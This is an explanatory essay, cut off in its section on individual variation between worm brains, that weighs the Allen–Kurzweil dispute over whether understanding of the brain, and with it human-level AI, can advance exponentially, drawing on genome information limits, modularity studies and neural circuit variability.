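# Can neuroscience progress exponentially? Brain complexity, individual variation and the path to human-level AI

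## The argument and the background it needs

The instruments of neuroscience, the scientific study of the nervous system, have improved very fast, and researchers dispute whether understanding of the brain can improve at the same pace. The answer matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), because some forecasters have assumed that engineers will build machines as capable as people only once scientists know how the brain works.

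The best-known version of the dispute appeared in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft who had founded an institute for mapping the brain, and his colleague Mark Greaves wrote an essay called "The Singularity Isn't Near". They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected a "singularity" around 2045. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil described the singularity as technological change so fast that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history", and he expected machines more intelligent than people to bring it about. Allen and Greaves did not rule this out, but they thought it would be "a very long time coming". They argued that the necessary software depends on a deep understanding of human cognition, and that each advance in that understanding makes the next one harder, an effect they called the complexity brake.

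A week later, Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine with *Kurzweil Responds*. He complained that his critics had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which he had written to answer such objections, including the claim that the brain is too complicated.

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can. The singularity is a more extreme event, but Allen and Greaves's argument is still relevant to human-level AI, because machines must reach human ability before they can far exceed it.

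### Neurons, synapses and circuits

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It receives signals from other neurons, mostly on branching fibres called dendrites, and when the combined input is strong enough, it sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along another fibre, the axon. The axon meets the next cell at a junction called a synapse, which the signal usually crosses as a chemical called a neurotransmitter. Synapses vary in strength and change with experience, and most neuroscientists think those changes are a large part of how brains learn. A neural circuit is a set of connected neurons that do a job together, such as locating a sound from the tiny difference in when it reaches each ear.

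Neuroscientists group neurons into cell types, whose members share a shape, a pattern of connections or a pattern of gene activity. Researchers treat the members of a type as interchangeable for some purpose. The "neurons" in AI software are much simpler. They go back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who treated each brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, as Quanta Magazine recounted in *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025).

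A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and on the order of 100 trillion synapses, or a little over a thousand synapses per neuron on average. In 2001, Kurzweil used rounder figures of 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023. Allen and Greaves did not particularly dispute such totals, but they were concerned with how many *different* things there are among the 86 billion neurons. A memory chip also has billions of parts, but an engineer who understands one of its cells understands nearly all of them.

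### The argument of Allen and Greaves

AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, broke the essay into premises in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015). The premises, slightly condensed, are as follows.

1. Human-level AI needs new software as well as faster hardware. Running existing programs more quickly will not produce it.
2. Engineers could get that software in three ways: from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch.
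3. Scientists are far from a sufficient understanding of the brain, and that understanding is not growing exponentially.
4. Copying a brain also takes understanding, because a good scan does not show how the scanned parts behave.
5. AI research is not improving exponentially either, and the complexity brake applies to it too.
6. Human-level AI will therefore not exist by 2045.

This is an argument by elimination, so the conclusion follows only if all three routes are ruled out. The two sides agreed on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Kurzweil accepted the first premise. In 2001 he called hardware of sufficient capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and he thought reverse engineering the brain was the most compelling way to get the software.

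Allen and Greaves supported the third premise in two ways. First, in the extracts collected in *Existential risk from AI*, they described scientific advances as "often irregular, with unpredictable flashes of insight" breaking up long stretches of laboratory work. Their examples from neuroscience included the discoveries of long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of a synapse after heavy use) and of the columnar organisation of areas of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer).

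Their other argument was the complexity brake. They wrote that a computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, whereas every structure and circuit in the brain has been "individually refined by evolution and environmental factors". The closer scientists look, they added, "the greater the degree of neural variation we find". The economist Arnold Kling, who quoted the passage in *The Complexity Brake*, thought cancer research and macroeconomics followed the same pattern, in which researchers make a lot of progress until the brake sets in.

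The passage contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that evolution shaped each circuit separately, in which case knowledge of one circuit would transfer poorly to the next, even if every human brain were identical. The second is that variation keeps growing with magnification, in which case a finished description of one piece of tissue may not fit another. "Neural variation" could mean differences between the parts of one brain or differences between people, and Allen and Greaves did not say which they meant. Kurzweil took them to mean that every circuit is unique, which is a stronger claim than "individually refined", and answered that the genome is too small to hold that many separate designs.

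Christof Koch soon quantified the difficulty. He was chief scientific officer of Allen's institute, and Allen's family foundation supported his work. In *Modular Biological Complexity*, Koch (2012) described living systems as large numbers of "highly heterogeneous components" that interact over distances from nanometres to metres and over times from microseconds to years. He argued that scientists would have to probe a large fraction of the interactions to understand such a system completely.

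The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar explained the calculation in Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*. A physicist can treat the interactions in an ideal gas as copies of one another because the atoms are all alike. Brain components differ, so Koch counted their possible groupings with the Bell number, the number of ways to divide *n* distinct objects into groups. Three objects can be grouped in 5 ways and ten objects in 115,975. For a visual cortex of 2 million neurons, the number is so large that the measurements would take roughly 10 million years, even if their speed kept doubling at the pace of computer chips.

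That figure is a worst case, since it counts every conceivable grouping as one that might matter. Electronic engineers avoid the same explosion by building circuits out of modules and considering only how the modules interact. Koch suggested that neuroscience could do the same. If the visual cortex consisted of ten modules, the count would fall to 115,975. Jogalekar thought it common sense that the brain is modular but far from clear how to define the modules, which might change from one moment to the next. The strength of the brake thus depends on how much repetition and modularity the brain has, which scientists can measure.

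Cannon (2011) objected to the fourth premise, on copying, within days. He replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this objection with an analogy that Big Think quoted in *Reaching the Singularity*. They argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer must also know "how everything functions together".

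Robin Hanson, an economist whom John Horgan interviewed in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, took a position between the two. He said that to copy a brain, engineers must know how each cell type processes signals, but not why the whole arrangement works. If he is right, copying a brain requires some neuroscience, but much less than Allen and Greaves supposed. How much less depends on the number of cell types and on whether cells of the same type are interchangeable.

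### Exponential growth and Kurzweil's law

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, so its doubling time is fixed. Suppose a laboratory can record from 100 neurons at once and doubles that number every two years. It will record from 3,200 neurons after ten years and 102,400 after twenty. If it instead added 100 neurons every two years, it would reach 600 after ten years and 1,100 after twenty. Exponential growth can also be slow. A quantity that doubles every fifty years gains 7.2% in its first five years, while a straight line with the same starting slope gains 6.9%, a difference that few scientific measurements could detect.

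Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that the capability and price-performance of information technologies grow exponentially, because people use each generation of tools to make the next. Kurzweil gave a small mathematical model of this feedback. Let *V* be the computing power that a given sum buys, and *W* the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. Together these give

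d*W*/d*t* = *kW*,

and the solution is exponential growth in both quantities. When he added growing expenditure on computing he got a "double exponential", in which the doubling time itself shrinks. He compared the model with 49 calculating machines and computers of the twentieth century. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

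In this model, "knowledge" means knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil kept the model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book of that year, and called it conservative, arguing that separate innovations multiply one another's effects. The model has no term for knowledge that becomes harder to gain as it accumulates. Allen and Greaves were proposing such a term for the brain.

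They also objected that the law is only an assertion that past rates of progress predict future ones, not a physical law. Such "laws", they wrote, will "work until they don't". The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) set long extracts from the two essays together, so readers can compare Kurzweil's two answers with the objection.

He began with thermodynamics. Each molecule in a gas follows a random walk, so nobody can predict where it will be, but the properties of the gas as a whole are highly predictable. He argued that individual technology projects are likewise unpredictable, but the overall trend in price-performance is regular.

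The analogy shows that a total can be orderly even when its parts are disorderly, but not that any given total will be. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas because it has an enormous number of molecules that move almost independently. Research projects are far fewer and less independent, since researchers copy one another and draw on the same funds, and one breakthrough can redirect a whole field. Kurzweil has no comparable derivation and relies on the historical record, which for computing is long and impressive. For neuroscience, he also named no measure of how well the brain is understood, comparable to pressure for a gas or calculations per second per dollar for computing.

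His second answer was that Allen and Greaves had confused a paradigm, meaning a single method, with the longer trend across a series of methods. Vacuum tubes, for example, shrank until they could shrink no further, and by then pressure to replace them had already grown. Each method follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat, and in Kurzweil's account the successive curves join into a continuing exponential. He applied this to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

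Whether a technology will have a successor has to be judged case by case. Commenters on *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, a post on the forum LessWrong, brought up the speed of crewed aircraft, for which the record dates from 1976. One of them replied that satellites had taken over the work of the fastest reconnaissance plane and that faster airliners would have had no market. Both points are fair, but the commenter was defending the trend by changing its measure from speed to the job that speed used to do. Defenders who can change the measure freely will seldom find a counterexample. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) made a related complaint, arguing that forecasts of rapidly self-improving AI rest on growth assumptions without enough support.

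### Data, understanding and AI capability

In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, Loeb (2015), a biomedical engineer and a sceptic, described Kurzweil's forecast as combining exponential growth in electronics with exponential growth in brain science, then extrapolating the resulting advances in AI. Growth in brain science needs to be separated into growth in data and growth in understanding. Data can be measured in units such as neurons recorded or bytes stored, and AI capability can be measured more roughly, for example by test scores, but neuroscientists have no agreed unit for understanding.

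David Linden, a neurobiologist at Johns Hopkins University, had built a case on this distinction three months before Allen and Greaves published theirs. In *The Singularity is Far*, Linden (2011) granted that data about the brain were accumulating exponentially, but he thought understanding was growing only linearly and that Kurzweil was "conflating biological data collection with biological insight". He pointed to genetics, where sequencing had become exponentially faster and cheaper, yet nobody could look at the finished human genome and see how a fertilised egg becomes a newborn. The important ideas about how cells silence genes had come slowly, from small-scale research. His example from neuroscience was the Allen Brain Atlas, a map of where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain, which he called a wonderful tool that had produced few "Eureka!" moments.

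Linden had spent 28 years studying the cellular basis of memory, and his examples are good. But his view that progress is linear is still a practitioner's impression, since he offered no measure of insight to plot against time. In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet likewise judged progress to be roughly linear in his own field and in others he knew. Such impressions cannot rule out a slow exponential, which would look much like a straight line over a single career.

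To produce Linden's pattern, the complexity brake would have to make the total data needed grow exponentially with the number of insights. Suppose that data about the brain double every two years, and pretend that understanding comes in countable insights. If the total data needed doubles with each further insight, scientists gain one insight every two years, so understanding grows in a straight line while data grow exponentially. If the total instead rises with the square of the number of insights, 10 insights take 100 units of data and 20 take 400. Each insight still takes more data than the one before, but the number of insights doubles every four years, so understanding also grows exponentially, at half the rate of the data.

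For Allen and Greaves's argument to hold, the difficulty of further advances must therefore grow about as fast as the data, not just increase with each advance, while Kurzweil's argument requires it to grow more slowly than the data. Neither they nor Kurzweil estimated how fast it grows.

AI Impacts made a similar but broader criticism. It noted that the essay's controversial premises all say that progress is too slow, and that the essay does not contain enough evidence to assess them. Others with at least as much expertise disagree with those premises. Comparable measures of accomplishment and rates of progress are missing for brain science and AI. Without them, even a reader who accepts that progress is slow and the goal is far off cannot tell whether a particular goal will be reached by a particular year. Exponential progress could miss 2045 by a century if it started from a low enough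 level, while steady linear progress would be enough if the goal were near.

Whether human-level AI depends on understanding the brain is a separate question, and the burden of proof falls on Allen and Greaves. If engineers can build human-level AI without an account of the brain, their forecast can fail even if neuroscience is as slow as they believed. Only their fifth premise addresses this possibility, by holding that AI research was also far from the goal and subject to the same complexity brake. Kurzweil's position was milder than his reputation suggests. He wanted findings about the brain to guide and speed up AI research, and he observed in his reply that much of AI had already progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions.

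## How much design information a brain contains

Kurzweil answered that the genome is too small to hold a separate design for every circuit. In the passages that *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* reprints, he said that unique circuits would require hundreds of trillions of bytes, and he called the claim that each circuit is separately designed "simply impossible". An earlier version of this argument had led to a dispute with the biologist PZ Myers in 2010.

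### Kurzweil's arithmetic

Picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 yes-or-no choices, because log₂(86 × 10⁹) ≈ 36. Recording the target of one synapse therefore takes about 36 bits, and recording the targets of 100 trillion synapses takes 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 450 terabytes, not counting synapse strengths. A more compact code could ignore the order of each neuron's targets, which does not matter, but it would still need about 28 bits per synapse, or 350 terabytes in all.

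The human genome has roughly 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so holds 2 bits, which gives the whole genome about 750 megabytes, rounded by Kurzweil to 800. The list of the brain's connections is about 600,000 times as large. Much of the genome is repetition (one sequence, called Alu, recurs hundreds of thousands of times), so Kurzweil also estimated its compressed size. His estimate was 23 million bytes in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, 30 to 100 million in a letter to Commentary, and 50 million in 2010, when he assigned half to the brain and equated that half with a million lines of code. The differences hardly matter to his argument, because the list of connections is millions of times larger than any of these figures.

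He concluded that the genome holds rules which the growing brain applies repeatedly. His favourite example was the cerebellum, a region involved in skilled movement, where by his count a module of four neuron types repeats about ten billion times. He thought the cortex repeated a more complicated module about a billion times.

The argument is strong as a limit on evolution, because evolution passes on its refinements almost entirely through the genome. Even if the whole genome described only neurons, it would have 0.07 bits for each, or one yes-or-no choice for every 14 neurons. Evolution therefore cannot have adjusted billions of neurons or small circuits one at a time, but it could have adjusted thousands of larger units, such as cell types. If a brain had 5,000 cell types, Kurzweil's 25 million bytes would leave 5,000 bytes for each, about as much as two pages of text. Allen and Greaves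 did not say how many "structures and circuits" they had in mind.

Kurzweil also concludes that the wiring is repetitive, but this does not follow from the size of the genome. A short rule such as "connect each neuron to a thousand others at random" can produce wiring that would take hundreds of terabytes to list, because a random pattern has no shorter description. The genome is too small to specify most connections individually, but they could still differ throughout the brain because of chance or experience.

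Researchers can check real wiring for repetition by trying to compress it. *Compression-based inference of network motif sets* (2023) did this for several small nervous systems, using models that account for each neuron's number of connections and for small recurring patterns. A random network the size of a fruit-fly larva's whole brain, with 2,952 neurons and 110,140 connections, takes about 850,000 bits to describe. The best model described the larva's actual wiring in 149,521 fewer bits, a saving of under a fifth. For the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, the saving was about a ninth. These results do not show the "massive redundancy" in connections that Kurzweil described, although models that also used each neuron's type and position might save much more, and the wiring in a human brain may be more repetitive than in a larva's.

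### What development adds

Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, objected that the genome does not contain the brain's design. He described the genome as a set of molecular tools with some conditional logic, and said the brain develops as cells interact. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's scheme. Biologists had to do experiments to learn how it interacts with three other proteins, because they could not have worked out its function from its sequence.

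Kurzweil replied that the genome figure was an argument about complexity, not a plan for building a brain. In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers argued more generally that when a process starts from a seed of information and interactions keep adding more, the size of the seed does not limit the complexity of the process. He said that counting the transistors in an Intel processor does not reveal how much information went into the software that runs on it.

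Information theory supports only part of this. One standard measure is algorithmic entropy, which *From Caenorhabditis elegans to the Human Connectome* (2014) explains as the length of an object's description in some language. In computer science, that description is the shortest program that produces the object. If a process follows fixed rules and receives nothing from outside, the seed and the rules together describe everything it will produce. The shortest program for the result therefore cannot be much longer than that description, however intricate the result looks. Interactions between cells cannot add information in this sense unless something enters from outside, such as sensory input or molecular noise. Myers's processor is an example of this exception, because programmers outside the chip wrote the software.

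His objection is stronger against Kurzweil's figure of a million lines of code, because the conversion from bytes to lines of code leaves out the machinery that reads the bytes. The description of a brain consists of the seed *and the rules*, and the rules include the physics and chemistry of living cells. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, point out that the genome doesn't have to encode any of this, from the folding of proteins to the tension in membranes. Software that grew a brain from a genome would have to include a simulation of cell biology, or some substitute for it, and nobody knows how long that code would be.

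### What experience and chance add

Kurzweil had said that the genome limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with its environment. Steven Novella, a neurologist, replied in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) that no brain exists before this interaction. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, depth vision needs input from both eyes, and the language areas need to hear language. A developing brain's environment also includes the body.

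In computer models, a single learning rule can produce different circuits from different inputs. Stanford University's *Learning* describes models in which neurons that fire together wire together. When the inputs come from light-sensitive and dark-sensitive cells in the retina, the rule produces neurons tuned to the orientation of an edge. Inputs from the left and right eyes produce neurons tuned to depth, and a mixture of delayed and undelayed inputs produces neurons tuned to the direction of motion. A scientist who knew the rule and the inputs would not need a separate theory for each circuit.

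Kurzweil accepted that experience and learning add a significant amount of information, and noted that AI systems learn too. But experience probably does not account for all 450 terabytes. To store that much in twenty years, a brain would have to record nearly 6 million bits every second, about the data rate of high-definition video. Some of the rest comes from chance. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) notes that noise in development and gene activity produces variation that cannot be predicted from the genome alone.

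This exposes a gap in Kurzweil's rebuttal, because Allen and Greaves had credited the environment as well as evolution, and the genome limits only evolution's contribution. His arithmetic could be correct even if every circuit in a brain were unique. Whether that uniqueness would slow science depends on the goal. Someone copying a particular person's brain needs to know how its circuits differ, but someone looking for principles can ignore any differences that don't change what a circuit does.

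### Why a short rule can be hard to find

Even a compact design may take a very long time to discover. An encryption program that fits on a page can turn a 128-bit key into an endless stream of digits, and nobody without the key can tell the stream from noise. The program and key are a short description of the stream, but studying more of the stream does not help anyone find that description.

A compact rule may also explain very little. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), gives the example of a rule for wiring a network, which is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This rule specifies an intricate and powerful network, but producing that network takes an enormous amount of computation, and a person who understands the rule still doesn't know how the network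 chooses its moves. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger similarly argues that the information in a brain must unfold through a process of growth that takes time and energy, with no shortcuts, according to Princeton University Press's description of *The Self-Assembling Brain*.

Kurzweil's 25 million bytes amount to 200 million bits, so there are 2 to the power of 200 million possible designs of that length. Neuroscientists do not have to search them blindly, because they can examine finished brains. But the complexity brake concerns how fast they will work out the design, which cannot be inferred from its compactness. Novella had proposed a very similar idea a year before Allen and Greaves. He wrote that decoding the last tenth of the genome was about as hard as decoding the first, but that in some other problems each 1% improvement might be ten times as hard as the one before. He counted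 understanding the brain among the problems whose difficulty grows faster than linearly.

### Koch's interactions and the value of modules

Koch's figure of 10 million years, for all possible groupings of 2 million neurons in the visual cortex, also concerns the effort of understanding. Koch assumes that measurement speed keeps doubling, which lets scientists get through *N* measurements in roughly log₂ *N* doublings. The figure is so large because covering all the groupings takes about 32 million doublings. If only pairs of neurons matter, there are 2 trillion measurements, which take 41 doublings. Adding groups of three raises the total to about 60 doublings.

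Almost all of Koch's 10 million years therefore comes from the assumption that very large groups of neurons might interact in ways that no smaller group reveals. If they do, the method would fail even for tiny structures. An axon's ending at a synapse contains about 1,000 kinds of protein, according to Scientific American, and the number of ways to group 1,000 objects has 1,928 digits.

Modules reduce the number of pairs of neurons that scientists have to measure, because most interactions take place inside a module. Suppose the 2 million neurons formed 1,000 modules of 2,000 neurons each, and each module affected the others only as a unit. Scientists would then have about 2 billion pairs to measure instead of 2 trillion. If the modules were also copies of one another, scientists could study just one, leaving about 2.5 million pairs, including the pairs of modules. Modularity and repetition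 each cut the work by a factor of about a thousand here. A brain could have either without the other, and Kurzweil's case depends on a good deal of both.

It is uncertain how far real brains break down into modules. According to Schierwagen (2011), the fundamental assumption of the cognitive and brain sciences is that components interact strongly within themselves and only weakly with one another. He treats this as a matter of degree, from fully decomposable systems to fully integrated ones. Researchers also have no agreed way to draw boundaries between modules. *Leveraging heterogeneity for neural computation with fading memory*, a study of small cortical circuits, recommends identifying groups of components that seem to behave as units, but concedes that neuroscientists have no clear idea of what level of detail is adequate. Jogalekar worried that even small additions might matter, so that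 two neurons and two proteins could behave differently from two neurons and one protein.

### The genome as a bottleneck

Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that brains are simpler than they look. Zador started from much the same arithmetic but drew a different lesson. He thinks animals function so soon after birth mainly because evolution has already wired in what they need. A colt walks within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the kind of burrow its biological parents dig. All of this has to fit in the genome, a limit he calls the genomic bottleneck. He estimated that the human genome is at least six orders of magnitude too small to list every connection in the brain, although his own figures give a factor of about 500,000. *Encoding innate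 ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the shortfall for the cortex at five to six orders of magnitude.

Small animals do not face this limit. The genome of *C. elegans* can hold about 200 million bits, and a table of every possible connection among its 302 neurons takes about 90,000 bits, so the genome has room for more than 2,000 copies of the table. Worms of one inbred strain have largely the same wiring. Evolution could have refined every connection in a worm individually, as Allen and Greaves described. The human genome is only about 30 times as large as the worm's, but the human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

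Genome size is only a loose guide to complexity. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours. Since the human genome could have been much larger, he suspects that its limited size is useful because it favours generic wiring rules that work in many situations.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a compact rule can produce a network that works before it has learned anything. They gave each artificial neuron a binary tag representing the molecules on a real neuron's surface. A small "genomic" network took the tags of two neurons and computed the strength of the connection between them. The researchers briefly trained a large network on a task, trained the genomic network to reproduce its connections, and then used the genomic network to rebuild the large one. They repeated this cycle many times.

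The large network for recognising handwritten digits had 636,010 parameters (adjustable numbers) and the genomic network had 1,973, a 322-fold compression. The rebuilt network scored 94% with no further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained one. At 1,038-fold compression it scored 79%. On colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the rebuilt network scored 76% at 92-fold compression, compared with 89% after full training. In the video game BeamRider, the network maintained its performance up to about 3,500-fold compression. The compressed rules sometimes transferred to new tasks. Rules learned from the photographs helped with reading house numbers as much as the full network did, but rules learned from handwritten digits did not help with pictures of clothing.

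These experiments show that a specific, useful ability can come from a rule much smaller than the network that has it. A circuit can therefore look finely adapted to its job even if evolution never specified its connections individually. However, engineers can often delete 90% of the connections in an ordinary trained network with little loss of performance, so some of the compression may only reflect redundancy. The largest compression here was also far below the factor of several hundred thousand that a human brain needs. The compact rule is itself a neural network, so its small size does not make it understandable to a person.

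Biologists have begun to find wiring rules of the kind the bottleneck implies. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and fewer than 3,000 of them make the surface proteins that neurons use to recognise their partners. *Inverse expression of Ten3 and Lphn2 across the developing mouse brain* tracks two such proteins and finds opposite patterns of activity in many regions, which suggests that one pair of molecules helps to wire many different circuits. *Constructive connectomics* proposes a way for the brain to wire itself without a simple list of its connections, which for a mouse would take about 10 terabytes. As cells divide, their family tree leaves gradients of gene activity across the brain, and growing axons could use those gradients to find their way.

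Other researchers have tested how much the exact wiring matters by replacing it. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) built models of fruit-fly vision from the measured wiring and then scrambled it. Scrambled versions with the same total wiring and the same mix of short and long connections came close to the real one but always did slightly worse. Versions allowed more wiring could do better, so the fly's circuits seem to perform well for the amount of wiring they use. This is evidence that evolution refined the wiring, though only modestly. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) used brain scans of human newborns, which show links between regions rather than between neurons. It treated each map as a fixed network and trained only the output. An artificial "small-world" network, with mostly local links and a few long ones, gained as much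 from its wiring as the newborn maps did. This suggests that a generic rule explains much of the benefit of wiring on a coarse scale, but the study didn't test fine circuits.

### The genome as a generative model

Mitchell and Cheney, a geneticist and a computer scientist, give reasons to doubt that scientists could read rules from the genome, even if it holds them. They reject the popular comparison with a blueprint, in which each part of the plan matches a part of the product, and they think "program" also suggests too orderly a set of instructions. Neither comparison would lead one to expect that genetically identical animals differ even when they grow up in almost identical conditions.

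They compare the genome instead with the middle of a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network. Engineers train an autoencoder by passing images, such as pictures of horses, through a narrow layer and having the rest of the network, the decoder, reconstruct them. The narrow layer is too small to store the images, so it comes to store what horses have in common. In the variational version it stores ranges of values, and the network samples from them to generate new horses instead of copies. In the analogy, evolution does the compressing, the genome is the narrow layer, and development generates the animal. Unlike the autoencoder, however, the embryo has to build its own decoder as it grows, and the variation comes from noise in that process rather than from sampling stored values.

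On this view, no stretch of DNA describes a particular circuit. Most traits depend on many genetic variants with tiny effects, and most variants affect several traits. Even so, traits can be refined individually, and breeders routinely change one while leaving the averages of others alone. Mitchell and Cheney explain this by "emergent modularity", in which combinations of variants act like independent controls even though single variants do not. They point to image generators that can change the age of a face without changing its expression.

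In Mitchell and Cheney's account, evolution could tune one brain system separately from the others, as Allen and Greaves supposed, while working entirely through shared rules, as Kurzweil supposed. But those rules are spread over thousands of interacting genes, so a compact genome may not make the brain easy to understand. The account is so far an analogy, not a tested theory. Mitchell and Cheney list as open questions what form the stored information takes and how much of development results from the physics of cells alone.

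### Does the cortex repeat one circuit?

The cortex matters most to Kurzweil's argument because it handles much of perception, language and reasoning. If it repeats one basic circuit, explaining one patch should help explain much of the rest. With roughly 10 billion neurons in the cortex, each of his billion modules would contain about ten. Researchers who mapped mouse neurons by cell type may have found such a module. In TheScienceBreaker, they described "microcolumns" of about ten neurons arranged in a hexagonal lattice. The neurons in each microcolumn had similar connections and fired together, and the researchers suggested that understanding one such module could reveal a lot about the whole brain.

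The broader hypothesis is that the entire cortex consists of copies of one "canonical" circuit. Zador finds it plausible because the visual and auditory areas have quite similar wiring, though each has peculiarities. But *The atoms of neural computation* (*Science*, 2014) reported that neuroscientists still did not agree that such a circuit existed, nearly four decades after an influential statement of the idea. One alternative is that the cortex uses several kinds of circuit, with one for classifying images quickly, say, and another for recognising patterns that unfold over time.

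Anatomists have found systematic differences between areas of the cortex. *Flowers and weeds*, a review of how circuits mature, notes that the main cortical neurons have larger and more branched dendrites, with more sites for incoming synapses, in association areas than in primary sensory areas, and more still in the prefrontal cortex. The rules by which activity shapes the wiring also seem to vary between regions. Novella warned against generalising from the primary visual cortex, which he called the lowest-hanging fruit. Its neurons form a grid that corresponds to the visual field. Areas that handle abstract thought have no such simple map, and each repetition of a module there may connect to the rest of the brain in a new and meaningful way.

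Similar anatomy need not mean similar computation, either. Dean, Corrado and Shlens (2012), in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, ask whether the regular structure of the cortex implies a single algorithm working on different inputs. It might not, just as two identical memory chips can hold different programs. Anatomy could also look more complicated than the principles behind it. *Is the cerebral cortex modular* (1990) argued that columns vary between areas, species and even individuals because the information stored in them varies, and that simple processing rules could produce all this variety from complex inputs.

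These positions differ on how much of what scientists learn about one area of cortex will apply to the next, but none of them requires billions of separately designed circuits. Neither the genome's size nor the shape of the neurons is enough to determine how much will apply.

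## How much brains differ from one another

Allen and Greaves wrote that scientists find more neural variation the closer they look. Biologists can check this directly in small animals such as crabs, worms and flies, where they can often find the same neuron in each member of a species and compare its channels, connections and activity, but the evidence from people is much coarser.

### One rhythm from many circuits

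Some of the clearest evidence comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Part of it produces the pyloric rhythm, in which a pacemaker and two other kinds of neuron repeatedly fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes a simplified model of this circuit, with three cells linked by seven inhibitory synapses. Nine kinds of electrical current flow through each cell's membrane. The size of each current depends on its conductance, which reflects how many ion channels (pores for charged atoms) the cell has for that current.

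Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder used an earlier version of this model in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004). They took five or six versions of each cell, with different conductances, and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths. They then simulated all of the combinations, about 20 million. About 4 million (20%) produced something like the pyloric rhythm, and about 450,000 (2.2%) also matched the timing that biologists had recorded in living animals. Some of these circuits had almost indistinguishable rhythms, although their synapses and conductances differed widely.

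Neurons also vary between real crabs. Each crab has a single lateral pyloric neuron, so researchers can be sure they are comparing the same cell. David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Marder reported in 2006 that three of the neuron's potassium currents differed two- to fourfold between animals.

Biologists use the word degeneracy for the ability of differently built circuits to produce the same output. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that a circuit has many more adjustable quantities than its output has, which means many settings must produce the same result. In a toy example, a neuron fires correctly whenever two of its conductances multiply to 16, so 2 and 8, 8 and 2, and 4 and 4 all work.

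Some of a circuit's parameters can vary more freely than others. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* examined a small set of artificially evolved circuits whose neurons all started and stopped firing in the same order. Seven of the 15 parameters varied across more than 94% of their allowed range. In the three-cell model, the rhythm withstands changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own conductances. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, which searched for working combinations of 31 conductances, notes that neural systems can be robust to some parameter changes and very sensitive to others. A single conductance can often take almost any value, but only if the others compensate, and nearly 98% of Prinz's circuits failed to match the real rhythm.

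Two circuits with the same rhythm may also respond differently to a disturbance. For instance, if an experimenter injects current into one neuron, the shift in timing can reveal differences in synaptic strength that aren't visible in the normal rhythm.

### Eight genetically identical worms

Connectomes allow the same kind of comparison across a whole brain. Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, mapped the brains of eight genetically identical *C. elegans* worms raised in the same conditions, six of them larvae of different ages and two young adults. They could identify each neuron in every worm that had it, and neurons that touched at hatching almost always still touched in adulthood.

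The synapses differed much more. Part of the difference came from growth, since a worm's brain has about 1,300 synapses at hatching and 8,000 in adulthood. The researchers therefore sorted the connections into three groups. Stable connections were present in at least seven of the eight worms and kept roughly the same relative strength. Developmental connections grew or shrank consistently with age. Variable connections followed no trend and were missing from some animals.

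In adults, about 43% of connections were stable, 14% developmental and 43% variable. Variable connections averaged 1.4 synapses and stable ones 6.6, so the variable connections contained only 16% of all synapses. Zador's point that these worms have largely the same wiring is therefore true if we count synapses, but much less so if we count connections.

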